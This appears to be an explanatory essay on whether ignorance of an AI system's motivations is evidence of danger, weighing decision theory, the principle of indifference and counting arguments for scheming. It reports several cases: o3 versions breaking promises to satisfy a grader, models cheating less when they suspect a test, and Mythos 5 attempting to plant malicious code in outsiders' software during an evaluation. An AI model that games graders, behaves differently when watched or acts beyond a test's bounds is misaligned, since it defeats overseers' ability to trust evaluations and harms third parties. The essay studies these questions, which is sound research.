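# When uncertainty about an AI system's motivations should count as evidence of risk

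## What is uncertain, and the two ways uncertainty could matter

The motivations of an AI system are the goals or dispositions that explain what it does across many situations, including ones that were not in its training. Nobody can yet establish with confidence what motivates the most capable systems. Developers have to guess from a system's behavior in tests what it would do with more power and less supervision. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about what follows from this ignorance. Some take it as a reason to expect danger, some take it as a reason for care whatever one expects, and others think it settles nothing by itself. The dispute draws on old questions in probability and decision theory about what to believe when there is too little evidence and how to act when nobody knows the odds.

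### Good behaviour with more than one explanation

The uncertainty begins with how developers train these systems. In deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, engineers start with a network of simple units joined by connections of random strength. They give it a task, score the result, and let an algorithm adjust the connections slightly to raise the score. After millions or billions of rounds the network does the task well, but nobody has specified how, and the score doesn't show it. Ajeya Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, compares the developers to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only a work trial and no references. Some applicants are saints, who want to help the child, some are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run, and some are schemers,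 who want the company for their own purposes. All of them have reason to do well in the trial. Cotra adds that optimists find the analogy too human, since a trained model might be closer to a tool or a bundle of habits than to an applicant with plans.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes a more realistic version of the problem. In reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader scores the model's outputs. One model might pursue what its developers intended, and another might pursue whatever the grader scores highest. As long as the intended behaviour scores highest, the two models act identically and receive the same reward, so further training of the same kind cannot favour one over the other.

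The researchers found a way to separate them. They took two copies of one model and trained each a little further on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. These versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training, so the rates do not carry over to a released product. Still, the experiment reveals something about motivation that an ordinary test would miss, so the ignorance is a matter of degree.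 The method measures how far behaviour follows beliefs about the grader. In Cotra's terms, it can distinguish a saint from a sycophant, which values approval for its own sake, but it has trouble distinguishing a sycophant from a schemer, which seeks approval in order to gain influence later, because both can get the same result.

Safety tests are also harder to interpret when models recognise them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports, citing the AI company Anthropic, that in 43% of the audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour. The worry is that models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a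 Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls tentative, that fits this worry. A sister model cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in 7% once the prompt included a line about a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. However, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. A gap between test and use is therefore a reason to trust the test less, but it doesn't show whether the system is better or worse than it looks.

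Even an actual misdeed may not reveal a model's motive. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people outside the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of why it acted. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the Institute disagree about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved, or the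 newer models may have known they were in a test.

A better test may not settle such disputes, because the test that would matter most is dangerous to run. *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats this as the central obstacle: to find out directly whether a powerful system would refuse a chance to escape human control, somebody has to give it a real chance, and a wrong guess may be impossible to undo. The obvious alternative is to look inside the system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for doing so, makes the case for them by pointing to another limit of testing: two models can give the same output for every input and still run on very different computations, one robust and one brittle.

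### Motivations, misalignment and scheming

Nothing here depends on AI systems having an inner life. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, defines a motivation as a pattern in the system's computation that favours actions the system believes will lead to some result. The result can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening one. The essay offers this as a model for predicting behaviour and doesn't claim that any part of the network is structured like a desire. Its sequel, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that even when all the candidate motivations produce the same behaviour in training, it matters which one is present because they may lead to different behaviour later. For example, if a system cheats on coding tests because of a general drive for reward, a more capable successor with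 the same drive has an incentive to find new and more drastic ways of getting reward. A system that cheats out of a patchwork of habits that were rewarded in training is much less likely to carry out a strategy nobody has seen before.

Misalignment means that a system's motivations differ from what its makers or users intend, in ways that matter. Scheming is the narrower case of a system that behaves well in training or testing in order to gain power later for other ends. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes schemers from several similar kinds of system, including those that fake good intentions only to score well on the task at hand. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current systems as increasingly like a drive to perform well in training and evaluations. It judges systems with that drive to be in many ways notably safer than classic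 schemers, though still a cause for substantial concern. So misalignment can be highly probable without scheming being equally probable, and an argument for one may give little support to the other.

### Credences, and odds that nobody knows

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Carlsmith's credence in scheming is about 0.25 if developers use standard methods to train a system that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and performs somewhat above human level. He says of this figure, "I'm just pulling a number from my gut." Cotra reports that other people's views range from dismissing the risk as made up and incoherent to being nearly certain that misaligned AI will drive humanity extinct.

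Credences are used to calculate expected value, which is the average of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a 0.1 chance of paying 50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 5. The calculation is the same whether the 0.1 comes from a well-studied lottery or a hunch, which some people consider a defect.

The standard terms for this difference come from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. An insurer cannot tell whether a particular house will burn down, but knows roughly how many in ten thousand do. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is too unlike any other. The first AI systems powerful enough to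 defy their makers would be such a case, because there would be no track record from comparable systems. People can still know a fair amount under this kind of uncertainty. Knight says they act on "partial knowledge", somewhere between entire ignorance and complete information, and the experiments on o3 and its successors provide knowledge of this sort.

### Two claims about ignorance

Arguments about AI risk often conflate two claims that need different support. The first is that not knowing a system's motivations raises the probability that it is dangerous. The second is that not knowing them changes what one should do, even if that probability stays the same.

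*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* is an example of the first. The essay observes that training on outward behaviour leaves many features of a system's goals unfixed, and concludes that systems made this way will by default pursue goals nobody intended. Getting from what training leaves open to what is likely to happen requires a further step, for instance a counting argument, which infers from the large number of unintended goals that a system probably has one of them. Anyone who disputes the first claim will dispute that step. The claim also does not follow from developers' ignorance alone. If they know nothing about which motivations a system has, they cannot say that it has bad ones. Some prediction may still be possible. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that one can foresee parts of a very intelligent agent's conduct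 while knowing almost nothing of its final goals. But then the probability is raised by reasoning about agents, which ignorance alone does not provide.

The second claim doesn't require a change in credence. Two developers might both give hostile motivations a credence of 0.04, one based on a long record with similar systems and the other only because she had to give a number. According to the second claim, the developer without the record has reason to act more cautiously than the other.

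Knight gives this idea little support, though people often attach his name to it. He wrote that when only an individual case is at issue, there is "no difference for conduct" between measurable and unmeasurable odds, because the person turns an opinion into a probability and treats it like any other. He doubted that intelligent people see many cases as isolated, but he made an exception for decisions that put a whole fortune or a life at stake. Handing great power to an untried AI system looks a lot like that exception. If it is, Knight's reasoning implies that people would act the same whether or not the odds were measurable, even though this is where unknown odds seem most alarming. His remark describes how people behave more than it argues for how they should, so it doesn't refute the second claim, but that claim still needs its own defence.

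There are three broad views of what the ignorance supports. The first is that it supports precaution, so protective action need not wait until somebody has shown that the harm is likely. The second is that it supports giving each possibility the same probability when nothing favours one over another, a rule philosophers call the principle of indifference. The third is that it supports neither, because ignorance is only a lack of evidence, and belief and action should rest on whatever evidence there is.

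### The deployment example

A small decision problem illustrates these differences. A company has trained a capable system and can deploy it fully, deploy it in a limited way, or delay deployment. Under full deployment, the system gets wide access and works with little supervision. Under limited deployment, it does a narrower range of work, with close checks and a ready means of shutting it off. Under delay, it does no work. The system's motivations are either benign or hostile, where "hostile" means that it would use whatever power it has against the people who deployed it. Let *p* be the credence that the system's motivations are hostile.

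| Option | Value if benign | Value if hostile | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | +10 | −90 | 10 − 100*p* |
| Limited deployment | +6 | −8 | 6 − 14*p* |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives each option's expected value, calculated from the other two columns. Full deployment yields 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −90 with probability *p*, so its expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* = 10 − 100*p*. The expected value of limited deployment is 6(1 − *p*) − 8*p* = 6 − 14*p*.

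Full and limited deployment have the same expected value when 10 − 100*p* = 6 − 14*p*, so *p* is about 0.047. Limited deployment and delay have the same expected value when 6 − 14*p* = 0, so *p* is about 0.43. Someone who maximises expected value therefore chooses full deployment when *p* is below 0.047, limited deployment when it is between 0.047 and 0.43, and delay when it is above 0.43.

The numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them. The example also leaves out a great deal. Delay might let a less careful competitor go first, or it might allow time for better tests, and real motivations do not divide neatly into benign and hostile. The example does show that a small credence can be enough to rule out full deployment, simply because the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. If the loss were −900 instead of −90, the lower threshold would fall from 0.047 to about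 0.0045. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and it would hold even if everybody knew the exact odds, so it supports neither claim about ignorance.

Suppose that the evidence allows any credence from 0.02 to 0.30. This range is narrower than the spread of opinion that Cotra reports, but it includes the lower threshold, so the best option depends on which credence is right. At 0.02, full deployment is worth 8 and limited deployment 5.72. At 0.30, full deployment is worth −20 and limited deployment 1.8. Delay is not the best option anywhere in the range. Choosing limited deployment when the right credence is 0.02 gives up 2.28, while choosing full deployment when it is 0.30 gives up 21.8.

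A developer who starts at *p* = 0.04 slightly favors full deployment, which is worth 6 against 5.44 for limited deployment. She then learns that her tests cannot tell benign motivations from hostile ones. If the first claim is correct, her credence should rise, say to 0.10. Full deployment is then worth 0 and limited deployment 4.6, so she switches to limited deployment without changing how she makes decisions. If only the second claim is correct, her credence stays at 0.04 and full deployment keeps its lead of 0.56, but she should still choose limited deployment because the 0.04 rests on so little evidence. A critic would have to dispute what the failed tests are evidence of in the first case and her rule for choosing in the second. If she accepts both claims, she has to avoid counting the same ignorance twice, once in the size of *p* and again in her reluctance to act on it.

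## Equal probabilities for unknown motivations, and the paradoxes that follow

The developer in the deployment example needs a value for *p*, the credence that her system is hostile, and her tests haven't given her one. The system is either benign or hostile and she has no evidence either way, so the principle of indifference assigns the two possibilities equal probability, making *p* 1/2.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace based his definition of probability on this idea. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) recounts that he divided the number of favourable cases by the number of all "equally possible" cases, and counted cases as equally possible when people are equally uncertain about them. The economist John Maynard Keynes later gave the principle its name. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) quotes his version, in which alternatives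 have equal probability "relatively to such knowledge" if that knowledge contains no reason for asserting one over another. So the principle concerns what a person should believe given what she knows, and does not imply that the alternatives would occur equally often.

Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, explains why the rule seems almost impossible to deny. Suppose a probability measures how much reason someone has to believe something. If the developer had more reason to believe "benign" than "hostile", or the reverse, she would have a reason to prefer one of them. By assumption she has no such reason, so the two probabilities must be equal. Huemer grants that this argument treats reasons as quantities.

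The rule has also worked. Poker odds rest on treating every arrangement of the cards as equally likely, and people bet money on them. *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973) adds the case of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who had no data on how often molecules have particular positions or velocities. Maxwell judged which cases were equally possible and used that judgement to predict how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density. The prediction seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it.

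### A chord, a cube and a choice about deployment

Assigning equal probabilities becomes a problem when there is more than one way to list the possibilities. Each such list is called a partition because it divides what might be true into separate possibilities. The best-known example comes from the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand. A triangle with equal sides is drawn inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle. If a chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle, is chosen at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle?

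One method starts the chord at a corner of the triangle and treats every direction as equally likely. The chord is longer than a side when it runs inside the triangle, which takes up 60 of the 180 possible degrees, so the probability is 1/3. Another method treats every distance between the chord and the centre of the circle as equally likely. Each side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, and chords closer in are longer, so the probability is 1/2. A third method picks the chord by its midpoint and treats every point inside the circle as equally likely. The chords longer than a side have their midpoints in an inner circle with half the radius and therefore a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

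Smithson's *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* retells the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's version, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot is 1/2. But a cube that size has a face of at most a quarter of a square foot, and if every face area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8, even though the information about the factory is the same in all three cases.

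The paradox also arises with finitely many possibilities. In an example from Keynes, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and nothing indicates which, so France gets a probability of 1/3. If we group Ireland and Great Britain as the British Isles, France gets 1/2. Norton reports that Bertrand himself took his examples, which involve infinitely many lengths and angles, as a warning about infinities.

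The developer's problem has the same structure as Keynes's example. She divided the possibilities into benign and hostile, but she could just as well have divided them into helpful, hostile, and harmless but indifferent to people's wishes. If an indifferent system is worth as much as a helpful one, the payoffs from the first section still apply, and the best option depends on how many categories she divides the benign systems into.

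| Possibilities, given equal probability | *p* | Full deployment | Limited deployment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, hostile | 1/2 | −40 | −1 | 0 |
| Helpful, indifferent, hostile | 1/3 | −23.3 | +1.3 | 0 |
| Twenty-one kinds of benign system, hostile | 1/22 | +5.45 | +5.36 | 0 |

With two possibilities she should delay, with three she should deploy in a limited way, and with twenty-two she should deploy fully. She can also raise *p* to 2/3 by leaving "benign" whole and splitting "hostile" into systems that want money and systems that want control. Somebody who already knows which option she wants can therefore find a list of possibilities that supports it.

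Assigning equal probabilities can lead to a contradiction even without changing the list of possibilities. Norton's course notes, *HPS 0628 Paradox*, give an example with colours. An object of unknown colour is either red or not red, so red gets 1/2, and the same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue. The object can be at most one of these colours, so the three probabilities should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 3/2. The same happens with "helpful", "indifferent" and "hostile" in place of the colours. So the remark that a system "either will or won't" turn on its makers cannot support even odds.

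### Even odds on human survival

Even odds also appear in estimates of the overall risk from AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity might avoid destruction. Scientific barriers might stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems are built, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity (the alignment layer), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems with destructive goals (oversight). Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, notes that "destruction" here includes near-extinction and the loss of human control over the future, within the next few thousand years.

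The model treats the four as layers of protection, all of which must fail for doom to occur. The probability of doom is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on to the fourth. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) calculates the result for somebody who has no further information and gives each layer an even chance of failing. The probability of doom is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

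Grossi then divides oversight of powerful AI into two kinds, one that would rely on other AI systems, which would have to be aligned, and one that would not. If alignment has failed, the first kind is unavailable. Splitting oversight's 50% evenly between the two kinds leaves a 25% chance of success and a 75% chance of failure, so the probability of doom rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.375%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) A third kind of oversight would depend on a ban on research, and is unavailable if the ban has failed. With the three kinds weighted equally, oversight's chance of success falls to a third of the original 50%, and the probability of doom reaches 10.4%.

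The figure is just as easy to push down. The four layers may not be the only ways to survive, so suppose we add a fifth for everything nobody has thought of, again with even odds. The probability of doom falls from 6.25% to 3.125%. If this catch-all turns out to contain four separate ways to survive, each with an even chance of failing, the probability falls to 0.39%. The highest of these figures is about 27 times the lowest, and all of them come from giving even odds to whatever is on the list. Grossi concludes that we have no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a probability or even a range, and so probably none for doom either, except conditional on some assumption about the catch-all.

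The refinements to oversight seem to be more than relabelling, because they add the substantive claim that aligned AI may be needed to control AI. Learning this seems to justify the direction of a revised estimate, but the size of the revision comes from counting two or three kinds of oversight and treating them alike, and Grossi could have divided them differently. The problem is worse for the catch-all, because by definition nobody knows what is in it or how many parts it has. Grossi adds that nobody knows how its contents would interact with the four known layers, either.

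### Looking for the right list

Defenders of the principle usually reply that some partitions are better than others. Huemer gives an example where this is plainly true. Somebody has a playing card in his pocket, and the chance that it is the four of clubs is 1/52 if all cards are equally likely. Nobody takes seriously the alternative calculation, which gives a probability of 1/3 each to a three, a four and anything else, then splits the four evenly between club and not club to get 1/6.

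The card case suggests always using the finest partition there is. This is easy for cards, because everybody knows the 52 possibilities. But there is no agreed finest list of an AI system's motivations, since any goal can be divided further by when, where and how strongly the system pursues it. Even with such a list, giving every possibility equal probability can prevent us from using past observations to predict new ones. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines 1,000 ravens, of which 100 have turned out to be black. If every way of colouring the ravens black or white that fits this observation is equally probable, the probability that all of them are black is less than 1 in 10²⁷⁰. Observing black ravens would never give anyone a reason to expect the next one to be black. Likewise, a developer who gave equal probability to every possible sequence of good and bad acts could watch a system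 behave well for years and still expect its next act to be bad with probability 1/2.

Jaynes tried to avoid choosing a list by intuition. On his account people go wrong when they are indifferent between events. They should be indifferent between problems: two problems that leave somebody in the same state of knowledge should get the same probabilities. Bertrand's question doesn't mention which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or exactly where it lies. If it has a definite answer, Jaynes argues, that answer can't depend on any of these. He pictures the chords as long straws tossed onto a circle of radius *R*, and looks for the density *f*(*r*) with which their midpoints fall at distance *r* from the centre. Because the observer's direction is irrelevant, the density depends only on *r*. Because the size of the circle is irrelevant, it must have the form

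*f*(*r*) = *q* · *r*^(*q*−2) / (2π*R*^*q*)

for some positive number *q*, and the probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^*q*. The method of random directions doesn't fit this form and drops out. The method of random distances has *q* = 1, and the method of random midpoints has *q* = 2. Finally, a straw that crosses one circle may also cross another circle slightly to the side, and the probabilities for the two circles agree only if *q* = 1. So the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws from a standing position at a five-inch circle on the floor, and the 128 that counted fitted the prediction closely.

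The result is impressive, but Drory argues that Jaynes had already determined the answer by treating the chords as thrown straws. Whether the circle's position is irrelevant depends on what stays fixed when the circle moves, and for Jaynes that is the straw. If chords are produced another way, the same requirement takes a different mathematical form. Drory derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same three symmetries, and describes a simple experiment that agrees with a different answer from Jaynes's. On this view, Jaynes's experiment confirmed his mathematical description of throwing straws, not an abstract argument about ignorance.

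Jaynes admitted that his method fails for another old puzzle, in which a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. The answer is 1/2 if every proportion of wine is equally likely, but 1/3 if every ratio of water to wine is equally likely. Jaynes wrote that the puzzle leaves so much unspecified that no solution can respect every symmetry at once. A question about the motivations of an untested AI system leaves even more unspecified, so it is hard to see how his method could produce a value for *p*.

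Huemer proposes applying the principle to the possibilities that explain the others. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag that holds only red, blue or green marbles, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Huemer puts the probability that the lamp is on at 1/3, because the marble could be any of three colours and its colour explains whether the lamp is on. Applying the principle directly to the lamp, which is either on or off, would give 1/2. In another of his cases, someone makes a conscious brain and puts it in one of four million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful. The physical state determines whether the brain is in pain, so the probability of pain is 100,000 in 4,000,000, or 0.025. It would be silly to make it 1/3 just because the brain's condition must be painful, pleasant or neutral.

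This is real progress, and it counts against the developer's even odds. "Benign" and "hostile" are like the lamp, because what a system is disposed to do depends on the strengths of the connections in its network, and those depend on training. Under Huemer's rule, then, she should apply the principle to the training process. But she has no equivalent of the 100,000, because nobody has counted how many outcomes of training would be hostile. If somebody had, she would no longer have the kind of ignorance that made her turn to the principle. Smithson points out that it isn't obvious how the rule applies to the cube factory either. Huemer concedes that people often don't know what the most basic level is. He suggests using the most basic level they know of and revising when they discover a deeper one. *p* could then change because of a discovery about how to describe networks, with no new evidence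 about this one.

Huemer also uses the rule to explain how anyone can learn from experience. Suppose we know only that a process yields either A or B. If every sequence of results is equally likely, we can't use a run of A's to predict the next result. But the process has some fixed chance of yielding A, and this chance explains the sequence, so Huemer gives equal probability to every value of the chance from 0 to 1. After *i* results that were all A, the probability of another A is then (*i* + 1)/(*i* + 2), which is 99% after 98 results. If this applied to safety tests, a system that had behaved well in all 98 tests would very probably behave well in the next one.

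Smithson replies that this assumes a chance that doesn't change over time. A rival to that constant-chance hypothesis is that the chance of A stays the same until the latest observation and is zero from then on. Both hypotheses give the 98 A's the same probability, so a run of A's can't favour either, however long it is. If the two start out equally probable and are the only candidates, the probability of another A is half of 99%, or about 1/2. Huemer allows for unstable chances and shows that a long enough run can overcome a small initial credence in stability, but his calculation assumes that without stability the past is irrelevant. Smithson's rival hypothesis instead predicts A's up to now and none later. It seems contrived for ravens, but the dispute over scheming is roughly about whether to take such a hypothesis seriously for AI systems, and the principle of indifference can't settle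 that.

### Whether ignorance has a number at all

Roger White defends the principle without offering a better list. In *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), he argues that the paradoxes would arise even if nobody used probabilities, so the principle can't be their cause. His example is a square of unknown size, but the argument also applies to the developer. Suppose her evidence supports "benign" and "hostile" equally, and also supports "helpful", "indifferent" and "hostile" equally. Then it supports "helpful" as much as "hostile", and "hostile" as much as "benign". Since "benign" means "helpful or indifferent", her evidence supports "helpful" as much as "helpful or indifferent". White would regard this as absurd, because the second includes the first and more. One of her judgements that the evidence was balanced must have been wrong. The principle applies only when the evidence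 really is balanced, so her mistake doesn't count against it.

I think this is a good defence of the principle as a claim about rational belief, but it leaves the developer with very little.

She knows that at least one of her judgements of balance is mistaken, but not which one, so she still cannot derive a value of *p* from her ignorance.

Norton accepts the conclusion that White finds absurd. Norton argues that a completely ignorant person should have the same degree of belief, *I*, in every claim that might be true or false, and that merging or splitting the possibilities should not change it. She would then have degree of belief *I* in "hostile", in "indifferent" and in "hostile or indifferent". *I* can't be a probability, because the probability of "hostile or indifferent" would have to be the sum of the other two. *I* + *I* would then equal *I*, so *I* would be zero. "Helpful" would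 also have probability zero, and the probabilities of all the possibilities would add up to zero instead of 1. Norton blames the contradictions on the further assumption that a state of ignorance must be a probability distribution, not on the principle of indifference.

He supports this with a version of the wine puzzle in which neither description is more natural than the other. The ratio of water to wine is somewhere between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water is too. Spreading probability evenly over the first ratio gives a 2/3 probability that there is more water than wine, while spreading it evenly over the second gives 1/3. The two descriptions are symmetric, so nothing in them justifies preferring one. Huemer could ask how somebody filled the glass, and the answer might well explain both ratios, but it would be new information.

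On Norton's view, a developer in this state can't calculate an expected value, because the deployment table needs a number for *p* and *I* isn't one. Huemer raises a related objection to anyone who rejects probabilities that come before the evidence. On the standard definition, the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the evidence. If those starting probabilities don't exist, the later one doesn't either, and no quantity of test results would ever yield a credence. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to keep the standard definition but drop the starting probabilities. It has less force against Norton, who is prepared to give up the claim that all belief follows the rules of probability. Less drastic ways to represent ignorance, such as using a set of probabilities, keep more of standard probability theory.

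### Why dice are different

None of this casts doubt on giving each face of a die a probability of 1/6. A die also has more than one partition, since it either lands on six or doesn't, but nobody is tempted to give six a probability of 1/2. Norton explains in a note that the principle of indifference concerns a lack of reasons, whereas a die has a physical symmetry, so for every fact that favours one face, a corresponding fact favours each of the others. People know that the die is a cube of even density and that the thrower can't control how it lands. Their equal probabilities rest on that knowledge, and they would give them up if they learned that the die was weighted.

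In the successes that Jaynes lists, equal probabilities seem to be justified by something known about how the outcomes arise. Card players trust the odds because shuffling destroys the original order of the pack, and Jaynes observes that tracking a card through a proper shuffle would take a "microscopic" degree of control. The straws he tossed at a small circle fell as predicted because a person who can barely hit the circle can't also favour some chords over others.

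Developers train an AI system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, so that, unlike in shuffling, some outcomes will be more likely than others. The closest case to a symmetry is one that Højmark and colleagues describe, where the intended motivation and the pursuit of the grader's score earn identical reward. But other factors also affect which model training produces. One motivation might be more probable because it is easier for a network to learn, or because it builds on something the network learned earlier. To infer equal probabilities from equal reward, a developer would have to show that these other influences balance out too, as they do for the faces of a fair die.

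## Counting the possible goals of an AI system

When several motivations would earn the same reward in training, a developer might try to predict which kind the system will have by counting how many there are of each. People use such counting arguments to conclude that the system probably has a goal its developers didn't intend. Carlsmith gives a careful version about scheming in particular, and says something close to it accounts for a substantial part of his credence in scheming.

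### A strict argument and a hazy one

In Carlsmith's example, a system gets reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well. Four kinds of system would score highly. The first has the goal its makers intended, which is to get gold coins during the episode. The second has a goal that always coincided with getting coins in training, such as getting gold objects of any kind. The third, a reward-seeker, has the reward itself as its goal. The fourth, a schemer, has a goal beyond the episode and collects coins only as a step towards it.

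1. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. It has to want coins, something that closely tracks coins, or reward.
2. A schemer can want almost anything in the long run (paperclips, staples, happiness) and still get high reward, provided that scheming is a good way to get what it wants.
3. So there are more possible schemers with high reward than possible non-schemers with high reward.
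4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The argument depends heavily on the proviso in step 2, and Carlsmith isn't sure it holds. Training might keep changing a system's goals even while the system plays along, in which case playing along wouldn't protect those goals. The chance to take power might also come too late, or be too likely to fail, to be worth waiting for.

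The strict argument counts only systems that get high reward in training. A cruder argument would count every possible goal, including those that do badly in training. This ignores the effect of selection. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, but factories reliably produce cars because they don't assemble the parts at random. Carlsmith doesn't rely on even the strict argument, because step 4 follows from step 3 only if training is about equally likely to pick any one of the high-reward systems. Training might instead favour non-schemers as a class.

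Carlsmith illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemers' goals for every other goal, or about 10³⁰ to one. If each small adjustment during training can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 adjustments are enough to cancel that advantage, and a very large training run might include more than a million. But this works only if the adjustments eliminate schemers' goals in particular. Rewarding good behaviour won't do this by itself, because schemers behave well too. Carlsmith's main candidate for a pressure that would select against schemers is the extra thinking they have to do. A schemer must work out that reward serves its long-term goal and keep watching for chances to defect, and this effort may make it perform somewhat worse.

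The version that he says actually moves him is the hazy counting argument, which has only two steps.

1. There seem to be many ways for a system to end up a schemer and still get high reward, at least if scheming is a good strategy.
2. So, unless somebody can explain why training would avoid schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

The strict argument makes scheming the most likely outcome, and nearly certain if the goals that lead to it outnumber the others by enough. The hazy argument gives no figure. Carlsmith calls it "unprincipled and informal", but he does think the number of goals matters. For example, a system might behave well in training because it wants the staff who built it to get a raise, but he gives this possibility little weight because it requires one peculiar goal, while a great many goals could lead to scheming. He also acknowledges that scheming may seem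 so plausible to him because people around him take it seriously and he is deferring to them.

### A count that predicts the failure of deep learning

Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything useful. Their parody concerns overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network has to compute something fairly specific to do well on new examples, while one that overfits can do almost anything on them, so more networks overfit than generalise. By that reasoning, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

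One example is a network that researchers trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, or about 10^430,100,828. The researchers trained the network on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 right, and these include every possible combination of answers to the remaining problems. One picked at random would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. The proportion that get more than half of the new problems right is so small that standard high-precision software can't compute it. Yet networks trained on those 992 problems do generalise to new ones.

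The count also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can express more functions. Belrose and Pope report that, in practice, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse.

Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent the bad functions, so a count can't exclude them as impossible. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data while doing badly on other data. These "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5%, and it missed the poisoned networks even though their connection strengths were similar to that network's.

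Belrose and Pope think both arguments wrongly rely on the principle of indifference, since each goes from "there are more of these" to "we will probably get one of these". They think the paradoxes about partitions refute the principle. They reject the hazy argument too, comparing it to many researchers' earlier worry that there were lots of ways for a network to overfit and still do well in training. Their credence that scheming will arise spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

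### Whether there is a goal to count

Huemer's restriction applies the principle of indifference only to whatever explains the rest. Someone who accepts it could still try to defend the counting argument by claiming that a system's goal explains its behaviour. They would then assign equal probabilities to goals rather than behaviours, and the overfitting parody would rest on counting the wrong thing. This defence would fit a system with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot, whether paperclips or staples.

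Belrose and Pope reject the view that goals are fundamental in this way, which they call goal realism. Their alternative, goal reductionism, holds that a system learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people who talk about its goal are summarising the resulting behaviour. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a separate slot for a goal, because an engine ready to serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for the current one. Engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling one from reusable modules.

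They also argue that we may learn little about what a system does from an objective stated inside it. For example, a hospital planning system might use a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, use a second program to score each plan's risk of a malpractice suit, and pick the plan with the lowest score. We might say the system's goal is to avoid lawsuits. But giving it more plans to choose from wouldn't lead it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. It would more likely find a plan that exploits the scoring program, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate.

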